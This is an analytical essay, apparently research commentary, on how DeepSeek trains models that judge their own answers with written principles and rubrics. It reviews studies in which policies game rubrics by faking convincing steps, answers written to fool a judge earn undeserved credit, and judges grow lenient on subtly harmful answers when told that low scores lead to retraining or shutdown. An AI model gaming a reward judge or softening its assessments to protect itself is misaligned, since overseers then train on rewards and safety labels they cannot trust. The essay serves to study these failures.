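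*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that models often miss problems in their own work. Three models wrote research reports and revised them, in one condition after reflecting on their own reports and in another after outside feedback.

| Model | First report | Change after self-reflection | Change after outside feedback |
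|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.20 | −0.54 | +8.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.77 | +0.09 | +11.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.76 | +2.42 | +15.35 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the best first reports, but its own reflection made them slightly worse. Outside feedback raised its score by more than eight points, and a second round added another four. In this setting, the model seems to have been limited more by a lack of information about what was wrong than by its ability to fix it.

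The experiment tested revision, though, and a judge only has to score. A model might be able to identify the weaker of two reports without being able to fix either. The outside feedback may also have revealed the grading criteria to the models. A rubric can give a judge similar help. If it includes an instruction to check the deadline against the official rules and gives the correct date, the model doesn't have to rely on memory. But if the model also wrote the rubric, the rubric may contain the same mistake the model would have made from memory.

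When people compared V4-Pro's work with Claude Opus 4.6's, they found that V4-Pro sometimes overlooked formatting instructions. A judge with the same weakness could easily miss these failures, but DeepSeek doesn't report whether V4 caught them when it graded answers.

### Gaming a rubric

A rubric lists the things that earn the policy model points, and some are easier to fake than others. Suppose a rubric gives 40% of the marks for a correct answer, 30% for showing the steps and 30% for a clear layout. A wrong answer that shows its steps in a clear layout can still earn 60%. The model may learn to produce convincing steps long before it learns to solve the problem.

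*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this risk when training a model to answer questions about images. An answer that fails any criterion marked as essential gets no reward. Where possible, a language model only extracts a value from the answer, such as a date, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model judges only the criteria that no program can check. On three training sets, the method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer.

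They used a separate model as the judge and trained it first. At first it handled 71.7% of the criteria correctly. Training it to imitate the combined judgments of several stronger models raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. This supports DeepSeek's decision to train its judge, although imitation alone produced nearly all of the gain.

Yu and colleagues then tested the judge on 1,000 flawed answers, 250 of each kind. The figures show how often it gave undeserved credit.

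| Type of answer | With program checks | Without program checks |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, the version without program checks was slightly more accurate, at 95.3%, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have had no reason to add the checks. But Yu and colleagues point out that while a scoring error only adds noise when the answers are fixed, a systematic error in online training gives the model an incentive to exploit it.

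The best version still gave undeserved credit to almost a fifth of the answers written to fool it, on tasks where a program could check about 60% of the criteria. A program can check far fewer of the criteria for advice and creative writing, so V4's judge may have been easier to fool, unless its greater ability made up for the difference. DeepSeek reports no comparable test of the judge in its account of V4's training.

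### When scores have consequences

A judge's scores can also change when it is told their consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In some runs, the instructions included a sentence stating that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

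The judges tended to become more lenient. The clearest changes came with subtly harmful answers, such as an account of dangerous chemical mixtures without safety warnings. DeepSeek-V3 normally labelled 38.7% of one set of 150 such answers unsafe. This fell by 6.0 percentage points when the instructions mentioned retraining, by 5.3 points when they mentioned shutdown, and by 7.3 points, or 11 answers, when they mentioned release.

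Equal leniency towards all answers would cancel out in reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-V3's leniency was uneven. When the instructions mentioned release, it labelled 15.4% of good answers unsafe, up from 14.0%, and the gap between subtly harmful and good answers shrank from 24.7 to 16.0 percentage points. A reward based on those labels would do less to discourage the harmful answers.

Of the 72 comparisons, 58 showed either leniency or no change. Gupta and colleagues find this result very unlikely to be chance, but they count no change as leniency and treat the comparisons as independent, although many reuse the same answers and baselines. The general pattern is credible, but less certain than their statistics suggest.

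They also ran a keyword search of the R1-based model's reasoning for signs that it was taking the consequences into account. They found none in 4,560 judgments, though the search could have missed an unusual phrase. Even so, a developer who read the judge's reasons would probably not have noticed why its standards had changed.

The judges in this experiment graded other models' answers under instructions that described the stakes. V4's specialists grade themselves, and their scores affect how they are trained, but nothing DeepSeek has published suggests that its prompts mention this. The experiment is a good reason to keep such information out of a judge's instructions, but it doesn't show that a model protects itself when it grades its own answers.

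### DeepSeek's argument for joint training

DeepSeek argues that a model that both writes answers and judges them can use its full reasoning ability when scoring, and that this makes the scores "highly robust". The argument is persuasive for questions with a correct answer. DeepSeek-GRM judged programs poorly partly because it often couldn't solve the exercises, and a model that can solve them should be better at recognising a correct program.

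Joint training could also keep the judge effective as the policy model learns new ways to exploit it, as long as DeepSeek continues to train the judge on new answers with reliable labels.

The argument is weaker for advice and creative writing, where reasoning alone can't settle what is good. It also depends on the human ratings. Continued ratings can correct the judge's standards when they drift. But if the ratings cover few kinds of answers, or if DeepSeek collected them all before training began, the model's writing and judging could drift together, and its answers would still score well. Using "a minimal set" of annotations would save work if the judge generalises well from them, but it would also make it harder to detect when the judge doesn't.

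DeepSeek's account of V4's training contains no experiment that separates these possibilities, no accuracy figure for the judge and no comparison with a separate judge of the same size. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether "robust" means resistant to tricks, consistent between runs or close to human ratings. A useful test would be to train two copies of V4-Flash on the same prompts, one with a shared judge and one with a separate judge that received the same annotations. People could then compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If DeepSeek also had people rate new answers throughout training, it could see whether either judge's scores rose faster than the quality of the answers.

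The best evidence DeepSeek offers comes from human ratings of the finished model. DeepSeek chose 30 professional tasks in Chinese from 13 industries and had people compare V4-Pro's work with Claude Opus 4.6's without knowing which was which. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time. DeepSeek says it used people because automated measures usually miss the nuances of open-ended work, a concern that applies equally to the judge that helped train V4.

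The result makes it unlikely that self-judgment badly damaged V4-Pro's professional writing, since people who had no part in the model's scoring liked its answers. But the set is small, with each task worth more than three percentage points, and V4-Pro's new architecture, new training data and more than ten teachers could also have affected the result. Training with a separate judge might have produced the same result, or a better one.

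## What do the written principles say, and where do they come from?

DeepSeek has not published V3's constitution or V4's rubrics, but Liu and colleagues published DeepSeek-GRM's prompts and several of its judgments in full. Those prompts and judgments are the best public evidence of what the company's written principles say.

### Four criteria in the prompt

DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each query, starting from four general criteria in its default prompt. DeepSeek's researchers wrote these criteria, with a scale for each.

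| Criterion | 9–10 points | 1–2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction adherence | Follows every instruction | Follows none |
| Usefulness | Comprehensive and accurate, fully addresses the issue | Completely irrelevant or incorrect |
| Level of detail | Ample detail on all aspects | Very brief, lacks necessary details |
| Relevance | Stays close to the topic | Completely irrelevant |

The judge then has to add criteria specific to the query, give each a weight, compare the answers and be "as strict as possible" when scoring them. Liu and colleagues object to handwritten constitutions, but the four criteria that accompany every query amount to a short one.

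The researchers used another prompt to train the judge on single answers to questions with a checkable result. This prompt lists instruction adherence, clarity and accuracy, and the judge marks each answer 0 or 1. Neither prompt mentions harm, fairness or rights.

The scales still involve choices. In one of the default prompt's examples, an answer that is broadly correct but contains factual errors counts as "Useful but Incomplete" and gets 6 to 8 points for usefulness. A user asking about the dose of a medicine might want a much lower score. In another example, a conclusion without an explanation gets only 1 or 2 points for detail, although some users want just the conclusion.

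The four criteria are least adequate for dangerous requests. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and one answer refuses while another gives a procedure. If the criteria are read literally, the refusal should score near the bottom for following instructions and for detail, while the procedure could score near the top on all four. Yet DeepSeek-GRM picked the better answer in 88.0% of comparisons in RewardBench's Safety category, where refusing such requests counts as the better answer. The model must have learned its standards on harm from something other than these criteria.

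### What the judge adds

Liu and colleagues print judgments for three queries. The judge wrote these specific criteria:

| Query | Criteria and weights |
|---|---|
| Review material for a neuroscience exam, using analogies or metaphors | Depth of analogies and metaphors 30%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity and organisation 20%, engagement and appeal 20% |
| Write a JavaScript function (one judgment) | Correctness 40%, initialisation and base cases 20%, loop and conditional logic 20%, output format 20% |
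| Write a JavaScript function (two other judgments) | Correctness 40%, structure and readability 30%, edge cases 20%, efficiency 10% |
| Correct the prices in a list of cryptocurrencies | Price accuracy 30%, guidance on analysis 20%, updated table 15%, clarity and structure 15%, risk disclosure 10%, recommended resources 10% |

Most of these principles turn the request into something easier to check. The student asked for analogies, so the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, assessed how deep they were. It also gave engagement a fifth of the weight, though the student hadn't asked for an engaging text. It scored the answer with more creative metaphors higher, 9 to 8, which matched the label. DeepSeek's scalar model scored the other answer higher, 0.47 to 0.32. A student with an exam the next morning might have preferred that answer too, since DeepSeek-GRM itself praised its coverage and clarity.

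The cryptocurrency user didn't ask for a risk warning either. Risk disclosure is the closest to an ethical principle in these cases, because it protects the user's interests beyond the request. It received a third as much weight as price accuracy.

In the printed judgments, the judge never calculated a final score from the percentages, so they are less exact than they look. In two of the three JavaScript judgments, the judge gave separate marks only for the four general criteria DeepSeek had written. In one of these, the program it preferred got 10, 10, 9 and 10, and an overall score of 10. The judge's own weighted criteria appeared in the analysis but received no marks.

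### The cryptocurrency case

The missing calculation matters in the cryptocurrency case, where the judge ranked the answer without prices above the one with "updated" prices, contrary to the label.

This is how the judge assessed the two answers in its critique:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer without prices | Answer with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price accuracy | 30% | Lacking | Good |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | Good | Poor |
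| Updated table | 15% | Lacking | Good |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Good | Poor |
| Risk disclosure | 10% | Included | Included |
| Recommended resources | 10% | Included | Included |

If an answer earns the full weight of each criterion it meets and nothing for the others, the answer without prices gets 55 points and the answer with prices gets 65, so the answer with prices should have won by the judge's own weights. Correcting a mistake in the critique widens the gap. The answer without prices contains no warning about risk, which lowers its total to 45.

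The verdict therefore didn't follow from the written principles. The critique doesn't show whether the judge used an unwritten criterion, such as honesty about what an assistant can know, or only a loose overall impression.

A good argument still supports the verdict. In the answer with prices, the assistant conceded that accurate live prices were hard to provide, then presented its figures as current. It also told the user that the rest of the earlier table still stood because it didn't depend on live prices, although that table was meant to include buying prices and targets. Someone who trusted the answer could lose money. The label would be easier to defend if the assistant had looked up the prices, but nothing in the printed conversation suggests that it did.

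Liu and colleagues say the weights may have been unbalanced, but these already favoured the answer with prices.

This was a test case, so it didn't train the judge. In training, the same verdict on the same pair would have earned −1. DeepSeek sampled four judgments per query during reinforcement learning. Suppose three favoured the answer without prices and one favoured the answer with prices. The rewards would be −1, −1, −1 and +1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The training signals would then be

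$$\frac{-1-(-0.5)}{0.87}\approx-0.58 \;\text{(three times)},\qquad \frac{1-(-0.5)}{0.87}\approx 1.73$$

Training would make the three judgments less likely and the fourth, along with its principles, more likely. A principle like "Provides the updated table the user requested" would be enough, even though it doesn't endorse invented facts. One pair labelled this way would have little effect, but many could teach the judge to favour confident answers over honest ones.

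Written principles don't necessarily settle which answer is better. *UltraFeedback* (2023), one of the datasets DeepSeek used for training, comes with principles for how an assistant should behave. Its truthfulness principle forbids "making up any new facts", which supports the answer without prices. But its helpfulness principle calls for "up-to-date information", and an annotator who couldn't check the figures might take that as support for the answer with prices.

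### Who chose the better answers?

People supplied only some of the preference labels. Liu and colleagues combined undisclosed internal data with five public datasets. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program compared answers with the known results. GPT-4 annotated the answers in *UltraFeedback*, and DeepSeek changed some of the labels because of quality problems.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which the company Scale AI had three to five people compare most pairs of answers. The annotators could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie. Their agreement was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The researchers then discarded outlying choices and dropped pairs on which the annotators remained far apart or had no clear overall preference. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.878.

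This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many cases in which people may have disagreed about which answer was better. A judge trained on the remaining pairs learns what these annotators agreed on and gets less evidence about contested questions. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The difference in helpfulness between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' overall preference, so a judge that writes about usefulness could often reproduce their choices.

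People had a smaller part in another dataset DeepSeek used, which came from a different company. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 pairs, of which an existing scalar reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73%, people labelled 17% and GPT-4 labelled 10%. DeepSeek used a slightly smaller revised version. So although DeepSeek presents written judgment as an advance on scalar scoring, DeepSeek-GRM was trained partly to match a scalar model's labels. About half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled concern mathematics, and fewer than 8% concern advice.

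For 6,709 pairs in the same dataset, based on prompts designed to trick a model, the Skywork team preferred refusals when the prompt was harmful and compliance when it was harmless. These labels teach a judge to prefer the refusal in the bomb example, even though DeepSeek's prompt doesn't mention harm. Someone had to decide which prompts were harmful, and DeepSeek-GRM's principles don't record that decision.

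Other labels mainly make a judge more reliable. *OffsetBias* (2024) targets superficial cues that mislead judges, such as length and familiar-sounding facts. In its tests, a judge based on Llama 3 8B got 23.5% right on 34 comparisons where length was misleading. Other preference data raised this to 76.5%, and adding *OffsetBias* raised it to 85.3%. Someone still had to decide that extra length was a distraction, whereas DeepSeek's "level of detail" criterion rewards it when a short answer would do.

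### Examples from DeepSeek-V2.5

Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM learned to write principles from an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The older model judged each training query up to three times without being told the label, and the researchers kept the judgments that matched the label. They dropped queries that the older model judged correctly every time.

DeepSeek-V2.5 writes the possible principles, and this selection lets the labels influence which ones DeepSeek-GRM learns from. For the patient who asks whether to stop a drug with unpleasant side effects, DeepSeek-V2.5 might write two judgments that put caution first and one that puts the patient's choice first, each favouring the answer that fits its principle. DeepSeek-GRM then learns from the two judgments about caution if the label favours the cautious answer, and from the judgment about choice if it favours the other.

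DeepSeek-GRM also learned from 1.07 million general instruction examples, about 85% of the data in this stage. These came from inside DeepSeek, which hasn't described their content. Leaving them out lowered the model's overall score on judging benchmarks at this stage from 68.8 to 63.3. It is unknown whether they also affected which qualities it rewarded.

The Safety results suggest that the preference labels weren't the only source of the judge's standards on harm. DeepSeek-GRM scored 87.0% on Safety even before reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's scalar model, trained from the same base model on largely the same preference data, scored 75.7%. Some of the difference may have come from DeepSeek-V2.5's judgments, the general examples or the base model. Writing out a critique may also have helped the judge apply standards that both models had learned.

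### What the base model brings

DeepSeek built its main judge on Google's Gemma 2, so some of the judge's preferences may predate DeepSeek's training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

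Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. Psychologists group the first kind of word under communion and the second under agency. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

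The researchers traced the difference to the language models themselves. If we imagine reinforcement learning turning Gemma into Llama, the reward that would produce this change is

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the logarithm of their ratio is 1.39, so the imagined reward favours "Freedom". Christian and colleagues weighted these differences by how likely the models were to use each word, so that rare tokens wouldn't dominate. "Freedom" then ranked first among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

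Training on preferences reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained small Gemma and Llama reward models identically on the version of the Skywork data that DeepSeek used. The difference narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely overcome the difference.

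Gemma's leanings could persist in DeepSeek-GRM even though DeepSeek used 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning alone. The estimate that 100,000 would be enough comes from scalar models with two or three billion parameters. Two other reward models, trained in a way that preserves the base model's ability to write text, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. DeepSeek-GRM also has to keep that ability, because it writes critiques.

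This is only a possibility, because the experiments measured one-word answers rather than judgments with written principles. Researchers could test it directly by training the same judge on Gemma and on a Llama model of similar size, then comparing how often each writes principles about relationships or independence. DeepSeek trained versions of its judge on Gemma and on three of its own models, which would allow a similar comparison, but it reported only their accuracy.

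### How much a principle leaves open

Two evaluators can read the same principle and still prefer different answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this to how courts apply broad legal principles to particular cases. They call this room for judgment "alignment discretion" and measure it on two datasets of human preferences about safety.

One study used 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". GPT-4o decided which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, and on many others none of them favoured either answer. Even when every principle that applied favoured the same answer, people chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in a dataset from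 Peking University.

When two principles conflict, an annotator's choices show which one they put first. If "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" conflict on 50 pairs and the annotator sides with "reject cruelty" on 40, its win rate is 80%. Buyl and colleagues used these win rates to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players, and compared the rankings of people and models. The figures show how often a model put two principles in the opposite order from people.

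| Model | Anthropic's data | Peking University's data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |

A random ranking would average 50%, so DeepSeek-V3's priorities were essentially unrelated to people's in Anthropic's data. In the other dataset, its priorities were the closest to people's of the three models. DeepSeek-V3 tended to rank "be helpful" higher than the other two models did, which could explain both results. The people who labelled Anthropic's data were choosing the less harmful answer and ranked helpfulness near the bottom, while the overall preferences in the other dataset were closer to helpfulness than to safety. All of these figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles, and another model might interpret them differently.

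DeepSeek-GRM's weights are meant to settle such conflicts, but they didn't determine the verdict in the cryptocurrency case. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. They had language models derive principles from three sets of preferences, then compared two ways of using the same list of principles to choose between two answers. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

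The wording could also be interpreted in different ways. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, it agreed with itself 81% of the time, so random variation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution needs to be evaluated together with the model that applies it.

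For DeepSeek-GRM, this means a developer who reads "risk disclosure, 10%" still doesn't know how much a missing warning will lower an answer's score. It would help to calculate the score from the weights, or at least to flag judgments where the score doesn't match them. Liu and colleagues suggest saving computation by writing principles in advance and storing them for each query, which would also let people read the principles before a judge used them.

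### Quality standards or values?

DeepSeek's general criteria can be read as standards of quality only. An essay for nuclear power and an essay against it can both be relevant, detailed and faithful to the instructions, so a judge can apply these criteria to either one without taking a side. Most of the criteria in the printed cases are of this kind.

The criteria define a good answer largely by what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a letter pressing an elderly father to sign over his house. The most persuasive letter could get full marks for instruction adherence, usefulness, detail and relevance. An answer that recommends independent legal advice for the father would follow fewer of the instructions and probably score lower. Counting the user's wishes but not the father's interests is a moral choice, even though the criteria sound technical.

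Buyl and colleagues' results support this objection, because helpfulness conflicted with principles about cruelty and racism, and people often chose those principles over helpfulness. The quality reading works well for the JavaScript function, where giving the user what they asked for harms nobody. It fails when the user's wishes conflict with someone else's interests or, as with the invented prices, with the user's own interests.

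DeepSeek-GRM can respond to such a conflict by adding its own principle, such as "Does not help to pressure a vulnerable person". The prompt allows this but doesn't require it. Whether the model adds that principle, and how much weight it gives it, depends on what it learned from Gemma, DeepSeek-V2.5 and the preference labels.

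## Do the principles change what is preferred or only make verdicts more reliable?

A judge might use written principles to decide what counts as good, or only to apply a standard it already has. Researchers could test which is true by changing the principles and keeping the answers the same.

If principles change what the judge prefers, replacing one with its opposite should reverse many verdicts, mainly on pairs where the two principles favor different answers. If principles only make the judge more reliable, good ones should raise its agreement with the preference labels on all kinds of questions, including mathematics. Reversing a principle might then make the verdicts more erratic, but it shouldn't make the judge consistently prefer a different kind of answer.

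A principle can also do both, or neither. In their work on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues filtered principles, gave them to another judge and removed them, but didn't reverse any. These experiments test the prediction about reliability fairly well, but test the one about values only indirectly.

### Keeping the principles that worked

Before developing SPCT, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help ordinary language models judge answers. They used RewardBench's Chat Hard category and the IFEval part of PPE Correctness, which covers instructions a program can check. For each question, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times. The researchers kept the principles that had led to the labelled answer and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B. They later repeated the test with principles from DeepSeek-GRM.

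| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

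GPT-4o didn't judge better with its own principles, but it did with the filtered ones. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that proper principles guide a judge better. However, they chose those principles using the labels for the same questions they then tested on.

The principles were filtered using the labels, as were the example judgments from which DeepSeek-GRM learned. The filter can keep a principle favouring brevity for one question and a principle favouring thoroughness for another, depending on whether the label favours the short or the long answer. Each remaining principle is therefore a hint about the label. The same gain for GPT-4o can't be expected on new questions, which have no label to filter by.

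Even with this hint, GPT-4o gained only 1.7 points on Chat Hard and still disagreed with more than a fifth of the labels. On some questions, all four attempts may have failed, leaving no principle to keep. Liu and colleagues don't explain what they did in such cases. On the other questions, a principle that had once led to the labelled answer must sometimes have failed to do so again, so the principle was evidently only one influence on the verdict.

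Gemma provides better evidence that principles make verdicts more reliable. Using its own unfiltered principles raised its Chat Hard score by 4.9 points, although Liu and colleagues say that self-generated principles barely help. Because Gemma generated these principles itself, they are unlikely to have introduced values it lacked. More probably, writing them down helped a weak judge account for things it would otherwise have missed. Its IFEval score, however, fell slightly.

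### Giving the principles to another judge

DeepSeek-GRM's principles raised GPT-4o's Chat Hard score to 78.1, slightly higher than the filtered principles did, and without using the test labels. So SPCT had trained DeepSeek-GRM to write principles that a different model could use. GPT-4o's score was also very close to DeepSeek-GRM's own score of 78.3.

It is less clear why DeepSeek-GRM's principles helped GPT-4o, because DeepSeek-GRM generates them with the answers already in its input. If only the second answer names a source, DeepSeek-GRM can generate the principle "Names a source", which gives GPT-4o a strong clue about which answer DeepSeek-GRM favored. GPT-4o might then improve by copying that verdict. To rule this out, researchers could have DeepSeek-GRM generate principles from the query alone, or from a different pair of answers to the same query. If GPT-4o still improved, the principles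 would contain more general guidance.

*C2* (2026) measures how much a single rubric matters to a judge. Its researchers had a base model write a rubric for each comparison, then ran a trained judge with and without it. They recorded the change in the probability that the judge gave to the correct label:

$$\Delta = p(\text{label} \mid \text{comparison, rubric}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{comparison})$$

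If the judge gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.60 without the rubric and 0.62 with it, $\Delta$ is 0.02. For both base models, most values of $\Delta$ were close to zero. With one of them, harmful rubrics clearly outnumbered helpful ones. Good rubrics raised the judge's accuracy, and bad ones lowered it below its score with no rubric. This fits GPT-4o's result with its own principles, where the average barely changed. It also means that a judge with written criteria may be deciding mostly on other grounds.

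### Taking the principles away

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-GRM without principle generation. Its overall score fell by 2.4 points, and the loss appeared on every benchmark.

| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With principles, one greedy judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Without principles, one greedy judgment | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
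| With principles, 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Without principles, 8 votes | 83.0 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Removing the principles lowered scores on all three benchmarks, as the reliability hypothesis predicts. The loss was 1.6 points on PPE Correctness, where a program determines the right answer, and 1.9 points each on PPE Preference and RMB, where opinions about what makes a good answer matter much more. If the principles had mainly supplied values, the losses should have differed more between the two kinds of task.

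The voting results support the same conclusion, since voting helped almost as much without principles as with them. On RMB, however, eight votes added half a point with principles and nothing without them, possibly because the principles supplied different viewpoints, but this effect is very small.

Removing the principles also removes text the judge would have written before scoring. Some of the 2.4 points may come from that extra text rather than from the criteria in it. A fairer control would have the judge write notes of the same length about the query without naming any criteria.

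### Mathematics data and safety scores

The training data provides another test. Liu and colleagues removed everything that came from MATH, the set of mathematics problems, and trained two sizes of DeepSeek-GRM again. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, all data | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| 27B, no mathematics | 96.1 | 70.4 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
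| 16B, all data | 90.8 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| 16B, no mathematics | 95.0 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 74.3 |

Without the mathematics data, the Safety score fell by 2.7 points in the larger model and 7.8 in the smaller one. Labels that mark solutions to equations as correct contain no judgments about dangerous requests, but training on them can still teach a judge to read closely. This helps in the Safety category because some harmless requests there use alarming words, so part of a good Safety score reflects skill rather than a moral standard. For example, a judge that reads carelessly may prefer a response that refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?"

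The drop could also come from having less training data after the mathematics problems were removed. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they replaced them. But a general shortage of data would probably lower scores in every category, and the Chat scores went up.

### Where the harmlessness scores come from

DeepSeek-GRM's largest advantage over scalar models is on harmlessness, so one might expect its principles to contribute values there. RMB tests harmlessness with pairs of answers and with longer lists from which the judge must pick the best.

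| Judge | Helpfulness, several answers | Harmlessness, several answers | Harmlessness, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model (Bradley–Terry) | 64.0 | 33.6 | 51.0 |
| CLoud (critique, then a computed score) | 64.7 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| Pairwise language-model judge | 55.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 54.2 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 62.3 | 57.0 | 76.1 |

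The scalar model was slightly better than DeepSeek-GRM on helpfulness with several answers. On harmlessness, it did no better than guessing with two answers and trailed DeepSeek-GRM by 23.4 points with several. The pairwise judge, which picks a winner instead of scoring each answer, led the scalar model by 17.2 points there, so most of the gap appears without SPCT's pointwise scoring.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because both language-model judges write them. Liu and colleagues trained the pairwise judge as they trained DeepSeek-GRM, first on example judgments and then with reinforcement learning, and they prompted both for specific criteria with weights.

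The ablation puts a rough limit on how much the principles contributed. RMB's score is the average of four parts, so the 1.9 points lost without principles total 7.6 points across them. If the whole loss fell on harmlessness with several answers, and no other part improved, DeepSeek-GRM would still score 49.4 there. That is 15.8 points above the scalar model, or about two thirds of the original gap. This remaining difference must come from the rest of the system, including the base model, the example judgments from DeepSeek-V2.5 and the written critique.

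The detailed RewardBench results contain at least two apparent errors. The first concerns DeepSeek's two scalar baselines. The Bradley–Terry model's four category scores average 87.1, but its printed total is 81.7, while PairRM's average 81.7 and its printed total is 87.1. If the totals were swapped, the Bradley–Terry model's overall score across all four benchmarks rises from 68.6 to 70.0, about level with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9 without voting. If the category scores were swapped instead, the Bradley–Terry model's Safety score is 52.3, not 75.7.

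The second error is a duplicated row. CLoud's category scores for a single judgment are identical to the pairwise judge's, including 83.5 on Safety, and they don't match CLoud's own total. CLoud scores 56.2 on Safety with eight votes, and its true score for one judgment is probably close to that, because voting hardly changes its scores. This lower score suggests that writing a critique isn't enough to make a judge good at safety, at least when a separate component computes the score, although the duplicated row would lead a reader to conclude that it is.

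### What the KL penalty protected

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge on the training data while damaging abilities it had before. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its word probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the version from which training started. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

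where $\pi_\theta$ is the judge, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. At $\beta = 0$ the judge can change freely. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few subsets, such as Chat in RewardBench and harmlessness in RMB, and became biased towards some other domains.

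SPCT's reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. This evidently didn't preserve the judge's standards on harm, and neither did writing principles. Keeping the judge close to the reference model did preserve them, which suggests that it had acquired many of these standards before reinforcement learning began. The RMB scores agree with this: reinforcement learning added 2.8 points on harmlessness when the judge compared several answers, but almost nothing when it compared two.

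Liu and colleagues don't give scores for the collapsed judges. They also relied on the penalty to keep the output in the right format, so badly formatted judgments may explain some of the collapse.

### Why accuracy can't reveal independent values

All these experiments measure agreement with labels, so they can't distinguish a judge with different values from one that makes mistakes. Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions. The first has the same priorities as the people who labelled the pairs, but misreads 20 pairs and chooses the wrong answer in each. The second reads every answer correctly but puts the patient's choice above caution, and therefore disagrees with the labels on 20 pairs. Both judges score 80%, and both earn an average reward of 0.6 under SPCT's rule of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

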